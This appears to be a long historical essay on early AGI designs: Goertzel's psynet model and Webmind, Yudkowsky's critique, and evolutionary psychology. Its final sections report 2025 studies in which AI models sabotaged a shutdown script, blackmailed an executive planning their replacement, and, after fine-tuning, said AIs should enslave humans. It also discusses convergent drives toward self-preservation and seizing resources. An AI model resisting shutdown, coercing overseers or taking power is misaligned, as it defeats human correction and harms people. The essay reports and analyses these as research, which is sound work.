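The parts of Goertzel's system look for patterns, so his theory depends on what a pattern is. Goertzel (1992), in *Measuring Static Complexity*, defined it as a simpler way of producing something. Suppose that applying a process *y* to an input *z* gives *x*. The pair (*y*, *z*) is a pattern in *x* if

|*y*| + |*z*| + C(*y*, *z*) < |*x*|

The vertical bars stand for complexity, which might be length in symbols, and C is the effort of applying the process. The full definition also weights each term on the left. In *The Evolving Mind* (1993), Goertzel called such a pair "a short-cut to x".

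One of his examples is a string of 25 digits, 10001 written five times. A rule for replacing every 1 with 10001 takes 11 symbols in his notation, and its input, 11111, takes another five. Without the effort of applying the rule, the total is 16, less than 25, so the rule and its input together are a pattern in the string. The pattern's intensity is the share of the original length that it saves, 9/25 or 0.36. Counting the five replacements as five units of effort reduces the intensity to 0.16.

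By 1997 he also allowed for patterns that fit only roughly:

intensity = [1 − *c* · *d* / *s*(*e*)] × [*s*(*e*) − *s*(*p*)] / *s*(*e*)

*s*(*e*) is the complexity of the thing, *s*(*p*) is the complexity of the process that represents it, *d* is the distance between the thing and what the process produces, and *c* sets how much error is acceptable. When the match is exact, the first bracket equals 1 and only the saving in complexity counts. A rough match can still be useful. If a program replaces each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the meaning is lost, but the result can still be used to predict that a verb will probably not follow "into". In his example of an exact match, Goertzel took 1,000 repetitions of "100" to be 1,000 characters long and got an intensity of 0.8 for a program of length 200. The string has 3,000 characters, so the intensity should be about 0.93.

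The same formula can measure emergence, as the intensity of a pattern in two things joined together minus its intensity in each of them alone. For example, two identical strings of 20 random digits have no short description separately. Together they make 40 digits, and an instruction to write one of them twice might take 25 symbols, which gives an emergent pattern with an intensity of 0.375. Goertzel gave the example of camouflage, in which an animal repeats the appearance of its surroundings. He considered a system complex if its parts produced many such patterns by interacting, and he defined a mind as the set of patterns in an intelligent system.

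These definitions are exact but hard to use as measurements. They depend on the chosen measure of simplicity, and mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. In April 2002 Yudkowsky proposed an alternative in a post headed *Patterns and intelligence*. He based pattern on tractability, and asked how much solving the simpler problems in a field helps with the harder ones. Goertzel answered that his definition could already take running time into account. Yudkowsky replied that he had not seen this in what he was reading, but the 1992 paper includes it as the effort term C.

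### Processes that keep one another going

Goertzel called the parts of a mind "magicians" because they cast spells that turn one another into something else, though by 2001 he preferred "actors". Two magicians can create a third, and some create antimagicians, each of which destroys one kind of magician on contact. In each time step, the magicians first act on one another and produce a provisional new population. Matching magicians and antimagicians then cancel out, and whatever is left becomes the population for the next step. A magician therefore disappears after one step unless others re-create it.

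To take an invented example, suppose a man believes that his neighbour dislikes him. Three processes are involved: the belief (A), memories of the neighbour's curt replies (B) and a habit of avoiding him (C). They act in pairs:

- A and B produce C, because the belief and the memories make him keep away.
- B and C produce A, because he has bad memories and no friendly contact to set against them.
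- C and A produce B, because a suspicious, distant man gets curt replies.

When all three are present, each pair re-creates the third and the population stays the same. But if a friendly conversation creates an antimagician for A, only B and C are left. They produce A, which has no partner, and after one more step nothing remains. Of the seven possible starting groups (three single processes, three pairs and the trio), only the trio survives.

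Suppose that each process can also copy itself. If A disappears, B and C copy themselves and also produce A, so the belief returns one step after the friendly conversation. Any pair now grows into the trio, but a single process only keeps copying itself forever.

An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system tends to settle into. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. In the first version of the example, the trio's basin contains one of the seven starting groups, and in the second it contains four. The other three lead to lone self-copiers, which are also attractors. Larger systems can also have attractors that cycle or never exactly repeat.

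Goertzel saw thoughts, feelings and beliefs as self-producing groups of this sort, which he called "structural conspiracies". On his account, a belief can survive either because it helps the person achieve goals or because its parts keep re-creating one another. He thought that many irrational beliefs survive mainly in the second way, but that sensible ones may also have to survive that way for a while before they prove useful.

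### The dual network

The psynet model's central claim is that in a working mind these groups settle into one large structure, the dual network, which combines a hierarchy with a web of associations. In the hierarchy, simple processes build up into more complex ones, which in turn control them. For example, vision builds shapes from lines and scenes from shapes, and throwing a ball involves turning a general intention into commands to individual muscles. The web is memory, in which each item is linked to others that share patterns with it. Goertzel compared the combination to a library catalogue that reorganizes itself. Each topic is linked to related topics as well as to broader and narrower ones, and a new subtopic makes sense only if its contents are related to one another.

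His formal definition places magicians at the nodes of a graph and gives the graph two scores. The first, for associations, is the average amount of emergent pattern that nearby magicians recognize between a node and its neighbours. The second, for hierarchy, is *wx*/|*H*|², where |*H*| is the size of the network. Here *w* covers cases in which magicians on one level act on the level below to produce magicians on the level below that, and *x* is the amount of emergent pattern that magicians recognize among those two levels below them. The product of the two scores is the degree to which the graph is a dual network, so a pure hierarchy and a web with no levels both score zero. Goertzel admitted that the definition was unsightly and only one of many possible.

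Goertzel used a puzzle from logic to show what the dual network could do. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose I both love and do not love my mother. Because I love her, it is true that either I love her or cats can fly. Because I do not love her, the first option is false, so cats can fly. People with mixed feelings about their mothers do not draw this conclusion. Goertzel's explanation was that the mind joins two ideas only when some pattern relates them. No pattern relates mothers to flying cats, so nobody forms the "either...or" statement that the argument needs.

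His second defence was that any process reasoning this way by accident would accept every statement, recognize patterns badly and soon lose out to better ones. This assumes the mind rewards processes for being useful. A system of competing processes can also reward ones that contribute nothing, as Eurisko did with its rule H59, which credited itself with discoveries it had not made.

By 2001 Goertzel had added an explanation that minds need to reason to make up for what they have forgotten or never saw. A mind has limited memory, so it keeps the generalization "birds fly" and forgets most of the birds. It can still infer that birds can fall, because birds fly and flying things can fall. If it remembered enough cases, it could recall a bird falling instead. Limited resources also explain why short-term memory is small. A mind that examines every combination of its current contents has 128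 to consider for seven items, and more than a million for 20.

### From the model to Webmind

Goertzel's team wrote Webmind in the programming language Java. The bottom layer, the "Mind OS", let actors exchange messages and share processor time, and everything else ran on top of it. The main parts of the theory had counterparts in the program:

| Psynet model | Webmind |
|---|---|
| Magicians | Nodes, links and moving agents |
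| Peirce's law of mind | Activation that spreads along links and helps to decide how much processor time each node gets |
| Recognizing patterns | "Wanderers", agents that travel between nodes, compare them and build links |
| Creating magicians | Processes that merge nodes, split them or turn a combination of links into a new node |
| Destroying magicians | Deletion of unimportant nodes and links |
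| Web of associations | Links for similarity and loose association |
| Hierarchy | Inheritance links, such as one from "cat" to "animal" |

Webmind had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. Some nodes contained small programs, called schemas, for acting and thinking. To learn a new schema, Webmind used a method based on natural selection to combine and alter old ones that had worked for similar goals. It judged the results using reasoning derived from Wang's NARS. Goertzel placed components for short-term memory, language, planning and other jobs around this "cognitive core". Most were copies of the core with a different mix of processes, just as regions of the brain are different arrangements of neurons.

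The team had written much of this code by March 2001, but Goertzel said version 0.5 was probably too slow and memory-intensive to run everything in the core fully. The engineers had not been able to test all the processes in realistic situations "or in interesting combinations", and they were already redesigning the core. The program also had a great many settings that affected one another, and it ran too slowly for the team to tune them automatically. Goertzel reported that settings that suited a module by itself were usually at least acceptable when it ran with the others.

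The first complete version would still have to learn like a child. Goertzel planned a "Baby Webmind" whose environment would be computer files. People would talk to it through a chat window and reward or punish it by pressing a button. He also planned for people to enter common-sense facts in a formal language called KNOW, in which "John gives the book to Mary" begins `[give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)]`. This looks a lot like Cyc, which he had dismissed as a somewhat useful database with an ordinary inference engine, but he insisted that such facts could only supplement experience.

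Webmind's most impressive reported results were in finance. In a company paper, Goertzel reported that it predicted the direction of the Dow Jones index correctly 63.5% of the time from numbers alone and 90.0% of the time when it also analysed news. With news, its simulated trading made an annual profit of 172.3%. These figures are hard to believe, because nobody is known to predict a major stock index from day to day with anything like 90% accuracy. A simulation can produce such numbers if information from the future leaks into the test. Even if the figures were right, they would show that news helps to predict prices, not that a mind had begun to emerge.

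### Yudkowsky's criticism

*Wild Computing* (Goertzel, 1999) described Webmind's architecture for the general reader. Alexander Chislenko, who worked for Goertzel, asked a mailing list for a review of the book, preferably a favourable one because the author was his boss. Yudkowsky reviewed it on 27 March 1999, writing that Webmind looked very much like his own best idea for an AI from two or three years earlier, and that he could give no higher compliment.

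He had since decided that the idea was "fundamentally flawed". He argued that a mind must represent something before it can notice it, notice it before it can understand it, and understand it before it can invent. He credited the middle two of these four steps, noticing and understanding, to Drew McDermott. In Webmind, specialized agents did the noticing, but they communicated through a limited set of shared data formats, the nodes, so an agent could not report anything the formats could not express. Yudkowsky asked how Webmind could represent something like Copycat's bonds if its programmers had not thought to provide them.

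The obvious solution was to add more formats, but they would have to work together. If each of a hundred formats needed its own interface with every other, programmers would have to write 4,950 interfaces.

Yudkowsky continued in a second message, where he said that he had not read the book. He argued that Webmind had "no designed way" to build higher thoughts out of what its agents noticed. Higher patterns might still form, since all the agents used the same basic format, but they would be tentative because the system had not been designed around them. An agent could watch other agents only through the traces they left in the nodes, and would have to work out from these what the others had been doing.

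His own design at the time, Elisson, was supposed to solve the problem with symbols that spanned its modules. The symbol "cat", for example, would bring in both fur and meowing. But he admitted that he did not really know how the symbols would work, so Elisson had the same gap he had found in Webmind.

Goertzel defended the shared format in his 2001 account, though he did not mention these messages. He argued that a module for one job, such as parsing sentences, is not intelligent, because it needs a special kind of input and cannot adapt when circumstances change. A mind appears when many modules work on the same nodes and links, because each can then use what the others produce, and together they reach states that none could reach alone. In his view, the shared format that Yudkowsky considered a bottleneck makes this emergence possible.

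Webmind also had two processes that partly answered the question about bonds, since together they might build a bond that nobody had provided. One could join several links into a new node using a logical formula, and the other searched the whole database for recurring structures. Similarly, Goertzel told critics who found the system too symbolic that its schemas could act as networks of simple logical switches, and that Webmind could therefore do anything a system closer to a neural network could.

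That shows that the format could express a great deal, but not that Webmind could find the right expressions among the enormous number of useless ones. Goertzel reported that learning schemas took more computing power than anything else the system did, and he hoped to spread the work over thousands or even millions of ordinary PCs connected to the internet. Yudkowsky was right that Webmind had no efficient way to find higher patterns, though his objection was too strong if it meant that Webmind could not represent them.

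### Would the right structures emerge?

Both Goertzel's defence and his theory rest on the premise that suitable agents, left to interact, will settle into the structure of a mind. He broke it down into hypotheses and said what would follow if some of them turned out to be false:

- The Producibility Hypothesis is that a large dual network keeps re-creating itself. If this is false, he wrote, the psynet model is unsound and he would have to abandon it.
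- The Probable Producibility Hypothesis is that the dual network also has a wide basin, so that a system with an arbitrary starting point is reasonably likely to end up as one. If this is false, a designer has to choose the starting point very carefully.
- The Exclusivity Hypothesis is that no other abstract structure has such a wide basin.
- The Psynet Hypothesis is that a system has general intelligence if and only if the psynet is a prominent pattern in it.

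Goertzel described all four as unproved, though he was not quite consistent about the first. Elsewhere in the chapter he sketched a proof that a dual network is an attractor, by showing that adding a supervising layer to a self-producing network gives another self-producing network. Even if that proof is sound, it does not establish the size of the basin. In the example of the neighbour, the trio was an attractor under both sets of rules, but under the first set the only starting state that led to it was the trio itself.

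The last two hypotheses exclude other designs, and Goertzel offered less support for them. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel (1994) noted that animals and machines can move by means as different as legs and wheels, but suggested that intelligence does not allow the same variety. When a Japanese laboratory was planning to evolve an artificial brain for a robot kitten by 2002, he suggested that the brain would succeed only if its modules formed a dual network. He added that a clever kitten without a dual network would not disprove the model, because kittens are so simple, but that evidence that a kitten needed one would strongly support it. This was a weak test, because the result could support the model but not count against it, and nobody finished the robot.

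The early experiments went against the second hypothesis. In 1994 Goertzel tried starting with a soup of simple processes that transformed one another, and it failed badly. A collaborator tried a different version in 1997, which also failed. Walter Fontana and Leo Buss had met a related problem in the early 1990s in artificial chemistry, where small programs react like molecules. Programs that simply copied themselves tended to take over. Like the lone self-copiers in the earlier example, these programs were attractors but useless as minds. More interesting self-sustaining groups appeared after the researchers banned copying.

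After his failures, Goertzel sensibly decided to build in much more of the structure himself. According to the company paper, Webmind's programmers had coded the main structures of mind into it, flexibly enough for the details to emerge as the structures adapted to one another. By 2001 he was warning that anyone who started with a simple self-modifying program and waited for it to become intelligent was trying to repeat the evolution of life. Building in the structure made Webmind more practical but changed the premise. If the designers supply the hierarchy, the associations and a hundred specialized kinds of node, then a dual network in the finished system is mostly their work, and only the coordination between the parts is left to emerge.

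Coordination is important and reasonable to hope for, since nobody can plan every interaction in a system of that size. But Goertzel had no theory of which agents were suitable, except that they were the ones that would produce a mind. Minsky had the same difficulty. He wrote that agents lead to intelligence when they join in certain very special ways, and he spent most of his book trying to say what those ways are.

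Webmind did not settle the question, because the team never got its processes running together in the combinations that mattered. Goertzel had thought of a simple test for the finished system, which was to delete the node for an abstract category and see whether the rest of the network grew something similar in its place. He expected it would. Yudkowsky's 2001 milestones include nearly the same experiment, in which the deleted symbol is the one for three billiard balls. Yudkowsky never had a program to try it on, and Goertzel's 2001 account of Webmind reports no result.

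## Evolutionary psychology and the complexity of minds

Goertzel hoped that the parts of a mind would mostly organize themselves. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky admitted to a prejudice against emergence, because people could use the idea to predict any result they liked without explaining what would produce it. He expected that designers would have to supply a mind's machinery, as evolution had in people.

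For this he relied on evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Its leading theorists were the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, and LOGI works within their framework from its first paragraph. Two of Yudkowsky's bold early claims depend on their work: that no single principle explains intelligence, and that an AI will not be selfish, resentful or hungry for power unless somebody makes it so.

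### Why complex machinery is universal

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how there could be one human nature when almost everybody has a different set of genes. Their answer concerns traits such as the eye, which work only when many parts are present. LOGI calls these complex functional adaptations. Building one takes many genes, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, the shuffling would keep breaking up the sets that worked.

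Yudkowsky illustrated this with a simplified eye that needs five genes, one each for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve. Suppose that each gene is present in 20% of people, independently of the others. The chance of having all five is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or 1 in 3,125.

If each gene is present in 99% of people, the chance is 0.99^5, or about 95%.

Similar arithmetic shows the order in which evolution has to work. Suppose the lens gene is new and useless without the other four. If each of those is at 20%, the new gene helps only one carrier in 625, and selection will barely favour it. If each is at 99%, it helps about 96 carriers in 100. A new part can therefore spread only after the parts it depends on have become common. Once it is common too, later parts can depend on it.

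A real eye is less dependent on having all its parts than the one in this example. Even without a lens, it can tell light from dark, which is how eyes could evolve in steps. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome also tend to be inherited together. Tooby and Cosmides thought that species do not use separate sets of genes to produce alternative designs, but the ruff, a wading bird, comes close to doing so. It has three kinds of male that look and court differently, and in 2016 two research groups traced the difference to a block of about 125 genes that the birds inherit together. Such blocks are unusual, however, and they don't overturn the main conclusion that complex machinery has to be nearly universal within a species.

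The differences between people are then mostly differences of degree. No two stomachs are the same size or shape, but they all have the same design. Tooby and Cosmides gave the example that everybody could have the same mechanism for aggression, with some people's genes setting it to go off more easily. They also pointed out that although genes specify legs, the number of legs people are born with has a heritability of zero. Heritability measures how far genetic differences explain the differences between people, and people are born with almost no differences in leg number to explain. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba and ignore what makes one human slightly cleverer than another.

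The arithmetic doesn't show that every trait is an adaptation. Selection favoured bone for being rigid, and its white colour is a by-product. Other traits are noise, such as the effects of random mutations. The arithmetic also doesn't show that the mind has many separate modules, so Tooby and Cosmides needed other arguments for them. A single, very elaborate learning mechanism would need many genes too, so it would also have to be universal.

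### The attack on the blank slate

They gave some of these in *The Adapted Mind* (1992), a collection meant to introduce what Cosmides, Tooby and Barkow (1992), in *Evolutionary Psychology and Conceptual Integration*, called a "newly crystallizing field". In their own chapter, Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, attacked a set of assumptions that they named the Standard Social Science Model. They set it out in ten steps, which come down to this:

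1. Babies everywhere are born with much the same abilities, but adults in different societies think and behave very differently.
2. Something constant can't explain something that varies, so human nature can't explain the differences.
3. Babies lack the organized knowledge and habits of adults, so they must get these from the people around them.
4. Culture therefore shapes the individual, and only earlier culture can explain culture.
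5. The mind contributes a capacity to learn, which must work equally well on whatever a culture supplies.

Tooby and Cosmides accepted that babies are born much the same, but thought the second step was a mistake. The same mechanism can produce different results from different inputs. For example, one child learns English and another learns Kikuyu using the same machinery for learning language. They also argued that social scientists who gave up the blank slate had not escaped the problem. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz thought nobody serious believed in a blank slate, but he compared the mind to a computer that gets its programs from culture. Tooby and Cosmides considered this the blank slate in modern terms.

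They expected the mind to have specialized parts for the same reason the body does. A heart pumps blood and a liver removes poisons, and neither could do the other's job. Finding a mate and avoiding poisonous food are also different problems. They cited AI as further evidence, since programmers had found that even moving a few blocks around required a great deal of built-in knowledge. In their 1990 paper they called a mind with only general-purpose procedures "an evolutionary impossibility".

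They added that every theory of learning assumes something innate. If girls learn how to behave as girls by watching their parents, something must make a girl copy her mother and not her father. If she learned to do that, something earlier must have made her learn it. This regress has to end in unlearned procedures. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such procedures there are. One general method of learning with a few built-in preferences could end the regress as well as a thousand modules could.

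Tooby and Cosmides admitted that their sketch did "violence" to the views of hundreds of scholars and left out many dissenters. They also allowed that the mind might contain some general-purpose mechanisms, but Tooby and Cosmides (2015) were still attacking the assumption that it consists mainly of them. Yudkowsky thought that the same assumption had entered AI. He borrowed their idea of modules, but while their modules solve problems that our ancestors faced, such as choosing a mate, his mostly do jobs inside the mind, such as producing imagery, and any thought might use them.

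### Physics envy

Tooby and Cosmides noticed that psychologists defended general-purpose mechanisms for their simplicity, expecting a few principles to explain as much as possible, as in physics. They considered this the wrong standard for living things, because evolution has no particular tendency to build on simple, general principles. LOGI quotes them on this and applies the point to AI.

Yudkowsky used the term "physics envy" for the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. He thought it described most of the previous fifty years of AI research. One group would say the secret was deduction, another that it was parallel processing, and each expected everything else the mind does to follow. He compared this to expecting to build a bicycle from knowing that bicycles are made of atoms. Early promoters of neural networks had boasted that the networks had the same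 parallel architecture as the human brain. He replied that they could at most have claimed the architecture of an earthworm's brain, and that even that would have been wrong.

He also blamed physics envy for the way AI projects ignored one another. If a program is a test of the one true principle and it fails, nothing in it seems worth saving. He thought this partly explained why researchers neglected Eurisko's heuristics. They did reuse tools that work alone, such as search trees and neural networks, which he called generic but not general.

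Yudkowsky wanted designers to build a "supersystem", a set of specialized parts that depend on one another. He thought a supersystem would work only if it had the right parts doing the right things, and that complexity for its own sake was worse than useless. He also expected AI to develop in a different order from people. Our ancestors had extremely complex brains long before they had general intelligence, because evolution can't plan ahead and each part had to be useful when it appeared. Because human designers can plan, they could begin with crude versions of all the parts, already designed to work together, and get "a complete but imbecilic mind" that could then help to improve itself.

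The argument is weakest where it moves from human minds to minds in general, and LOGI itself gives reasons to doubt that step. Evolution builds on what already exists, so human thought may rely on the senses partly because the senses evolved first. Yudkowsky conceded that the failures of AI without senses proved little by themselves, since AI without other human traits, such as walking on two legs, had also failed.

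Yudkowsky's defence was that features that look accidental usually turn out to matter. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some biological traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the curved triangles between the arches and the dome. The mosaics on them look planned, but the spaces exist because a dome on arches has to have them. Yudkowsky answered that the spandrels "are still holding the roof up". His point supports his warning against partial copies of the brain, but it is not evidence that a different kind of mind would need as many parts.

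A simple process can also produce a complex mind. Natural selection is simple, and it produced all the complexity that LOGI describes. Language models consist largely of one kind of layer repeated many times, and they get much of their ability from learning to predict the next piece of text. The trained network is enormously complicated, so the models don't show that intelligence is simple, but nobody designed its parts one by one. Yudkowsky correctly expected a finished mind to be complex, but he was wrong to think that looking for a simple source of that complexity was a waste of time.

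### How modular is the human mind?

Buller, a philosopher and critic of the theory, summarized it in 2000 as the claim that the mind consists of "hundreds or thousands" of special-purpose devices. Cosmides had offered what became the best-known evidence for one of them, using a puzzle in which each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has D on one side, it has 3 on the other". They need to turn over the D and any number that isn't 3, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, about three-quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the person who is under age. Cosmides found similar improvements with unfamiliar rules about who was entitled to a benefit. She concluded that people have special machinery for catching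 cheats.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor was a difficult opponent for evolutionary psychologists because his own book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) had made modules a central topic in cognitive science. He thought that perception and language were modular but that general reasoning was not. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he asked what would activate a cheat detector. Some mechanism must first recognize that a situation involves an exchange of benefits. That mechanism is either general, because it can examine any situation, or specialized, in which case another mechanism has to choose its inputs. Fodor also argued that almost anything a person knows might be relevant to a decision, whereas a module has access only to its own information.

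In 2005 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett answered the question about inputs by comparing modules to enzymes. An enzyme mixes with all the molecules around it and acts on those that fit, so nothing has to deliver the right ones to it. Specialized procedures could similarly inspect a common pool of information, as Hearsay II's did with its blackboard. This explains how a module finds its inputs, but not how a mind recognizes what is relevant among everything it knows. The first problem is smaller for LOGI, because most of its modules serve every kind of thought and nothing has to sort situations by topic. But an AI built to its design would still face the second problem in full, because it would have to find which of its stored concepts apply to a scene.

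In *Adapting Minds* (2005), Buller attacked the idea that genes lay down the modules. A developing brain produces far more connections than it keeps, and experience helps determine which survive. He argued that this flexibility was what evolved, and that adult brains have specialized circuits because experience has shaped them.

A later LessWrong post, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, went further and applied the argument to AI. It traced the site's founding texts, most of which Yudkowsky wrote, to the theory of Tooby and Cosmides. It proposed that the brain learns nearly all its important procedures. Its best evidence was an experiment from 2000 in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed features typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see. The post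 also cited blind people who navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. Finally, it argued that the genome is too small to specify each connection in a large brain.

The ferrets are strong evidence that a piece of cortex can do more than one job. But they saw less well with rewired cortex than with normal visual cortex, so some specialization may be built in. The post acknowledged that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everybody, as one would expect of evolved modules. It also allowed for an innate reward system, rough layout and small set of circuits. Both sides therefore accept some innate structure and some learning, but disagree about the proportions. Even a mostly general learner would be a complex adaptation that everybody shares, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic would still hold, but such a learner would cast doubt on his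 expectation that programmers must design most of the parts.

### Stories about the past

Critics also complain that evolutionary psychologists can invent an ancestral purpose for anything. Ehrlich and Feldman (2003), in *Genes and Cultures*, called the field "a series of 'just-so' stories", after Kipling's tales about how animals got their features. They also rejected the idea that early humans all lived in the same environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the standard objections.

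Tooby and Cosmides had tried to guard against this. In their 1990 paper, they wrote that a trait's parts must fit together as if designed for a particular problem, and that showing the trait is sometimes useful isn't enough. If aggressiveness were part of an evolved strategy, for instance, large, strong people should tend to be more aggressive than small, weak ones, which researchers can check. This test works better for a mechanism with many known parts, such as the eye, than for a tendency such as overconfidence, which may have only one part that anyone can describe.

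Yudkowsky's own account of overconfidence shows the difficulty. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky imagined four people competing to lead a tribe 20,000 years ago. All are equally able:

- The first says openly that he wants the perks.
- The second wants to serve the tribe and expects to do about as well as anyone else.
- The third also wants to serve it and honestly but wrongly believes he would do far better than the others.
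- The fourth wants the perks and lies about it.

The first has nothing to offer, the second has no campaign promise, and the tribe may catch the fourth lying. The third can promise a great deal without lying. Yudkowsky inferred that evolution favoured people who sincerely overrate themselves and believe they want power for everyone's good. The explanation is neat, but he offered no test of it.

### Why an AI might not hit back

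This story was part of a larger argument that people wrongly expect machines to have human motives. Yudkowsky began the argument with the example of a punch on the nose. A person who is punched clenches his fists and gets angry without deciding to. A young AI might notice only that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it might ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it.

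He developed the point with the example of an AI that controls a city's traffic. If somebody who hates it pulls out a gigabyte of its memory, the AI can see that it now has too little memory to predict traffic jams. To see this as an attack on itself, it would need the idea that it has an opponent, which it might get from playing chess. It would also need a reason to think that hitting back would help, when in practice a crowd that saw a machine strike a human would probably want to destroy it.

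An AI that understood all this might still decide that retaliation was useful, but Yudkowsky saw no reason for it to develop a desire for revenge. People need an instinct partly because neurons are slow and a fight leaves little time to think. A computer can quickly work out each time whether retaliating serves its goals, and it loses almost nothing by doing so. A fixed urge would make it retaliate even when that worked against its goals.

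He thought the same was true of selfishness. Natural selection works mainly through individuals, so human goals revolve around the person who has them, but an AI's goals needn't revolve around anything. A young AI asked about its own welfare might answer, "The welfare of what?" On this view, an unselfish AI would have no selfishness to suppress. He attributed resentment of low status and the urge to overthrow a leader to tribal politics, and expected an AI to lack these too. He guaranteed that even an AI that set out to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about how humans had had their time.

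He summarized his reason as "complex functional adaptations don't materialize in source code". The argument needs three premises: these motives depend on complex machinery, only selection or a designer can produce such machinery, and nobody will produce it in an AI. It is a good reply to people who assume that any intelligent thing must want what they want. But it applies only to motives that an AI would have for their own sake, and he overlooked a third way an AI could acquire them, learning them from people.

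### Goals that serve other goals

*Creating Friendly AI* calls an AI's ultimate aims supergoals and the aims it pursues as means to them subgoals. Under the heading "Convergent Subgoals", Yudkowsky wrote that some subgoals serve so many different aims that they "will pop up even if not designed". His main example was becoming more effective. Another was survival, though he did not think it was a basic goal. He reasoned that an AI with a lasting aim needs the future to contain something capable that shares the aim, but a newcomer from the star Aldebaran would do just as well as the AI itself. An AI whose aim could be completed would have no reason to survive afterwards.

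His most alarming example was turning all the matter in the solar system, people included, into computing hardware. More computing power would help at least a little with a great many aims, and an AI that attached no value to people would have no reason to stop. Yudkowsky nevertheless wrote that convergent subgoals "are not a killer problem for Friendly AI". A subgoal matters to an AI only because of the aim it serves, and taking people apart for hardware would defeat the aim of benefiting them.

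In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro emphasized the danger, arguing that nearly any system with goals will tend to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers take precautions. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, he argued, because it can't play chess when it is off. His argument did not appeal to evolution or human nature, so Yudkowsky's argument about instincts does not apply to it.

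Yudkowsky and Omohundro agreed about much of the mechanism, and Yudkowsky had described it seven years earlier. They differ on how much depends on getting the supergoals right. Yudkowsky's reassurance holds if the designers succeed, but if they fail, his own reasoning leads to Omohundro's conclusion. Yudkowsky recognized this when he gave the hardware example as the main reason to make sure the first superintelligent AI was friendly. An AI might therefore seize power and harm the people in its way without any lust for power or grudge against them.

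Yudkowsky wrote that if programmers bred AIs by testing them on problems, the likely result was an AI that cared only about solving the problem in front of it, not a selfish one. The results of a 2025 test are consistent with this. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. Developers had trained such models heavily to finish tasks, so the models may have treated the shutdown as an obstacle.

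### Learning to be human from text

Another experiment from 2025 is harder to explain this way. Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. In one variation, some models still resorted to blackmail even though the researchers stated that the replacement would have the same goals. Yudkowsky's goal-driven AI should have accepted such a replacement, since it would serve the AI's goals equally well.

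They may not have believed the emails. The scenario was also contrived, with an affair and a deadline placed where the model could hardly miss them. In stories, a threatened character with a secret to exploit tends to use it, and a model trained on a vast number of stories may simply have continued this one the same way.

Yudkowsky had considered this possibility in a footnote, writing that a "fairly stupid AI" might find the idea of punching back in human literature, but might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. He did not expect a capable AI to get its behaviour this way. Language models do learn by imitating human writing, and in February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

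A model also produced the kind of speeches he had ruled out. In February 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user about them. The examples contained nothing about power or humans. The trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and in some of them it declared that AIs should enslave humans. Training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a class had no such effect. The model seems to have learned what sort of character would deceive people in this way, and then to have played that character elsewhere.

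OpenAI researchers found support for this explanation a few months later. They identified a pattern of activity inside a model that grew stronger after similar training and, in ordinary text, was strongest in quotations from morally dubious characters. Yudkowsky's premise that motives must come from somewhere therefore still holds, but he did not foresee that human writing would be enough to supply them. It is less clear whether such a model has anything like a human drive, because the same researchers undid most of the change with a few hundred examples of good behaviour, and there is no known way to remove a person's resentment so easily.

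## The small place given to neural networks and statistical learning

Language models picked up human motives because they learned nearly everything from data. Except for Peter Voss, the designers of 1998–2002 mostly planned a much smaller role for this kind of learning. They expected programmers to write the main parts of a mind and to use neural networks as supporting components.

### Pattern-catchers

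When Yudkowsky announced his draft of *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), its contents list had no heading for neural networks. Three days later he added a section on "pattern-catchers", which covered them together with evolutionary programming, in which a computer keeps the best of many varied programs and varies them again. He suggested that evolving processes could supply intuitions and help form symbols, but he did not want to evolve the AI as a whole. Evolution needs a large population, and he thought computers would be able to run one self-improving AI well before they could run a thousand.

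The same day, Yudkowsky told another list member that programmers should use neural networks only "as a last resort". He wanted someone to work out what the brain does and then program it deliberately, because a trained system is hard to untangle. Two days later he added a related reason. A seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time, and it could test each module by its speed or, for a chess module, by whether it beat Deep Blue. Pattern-catchers such as neural networks do not separate easily into modules. A network that improved itself as a whole would also need an outside problem to measure its progress, because measuring its skill at self-improvement would be circular.

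Emmanuel Charpentier, another list member, thought an AI should be a kind of neural network because the brain is one. Yudkowsky replied that flatworms have neural networks too, and that human brains use "more powerful principles". The next day he compared the brain to a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet runs on silicon, but nobody could learn what a column total is by studying the atoms, and he thought the properties of small neural networks might reveal as little about the brain as a whole.

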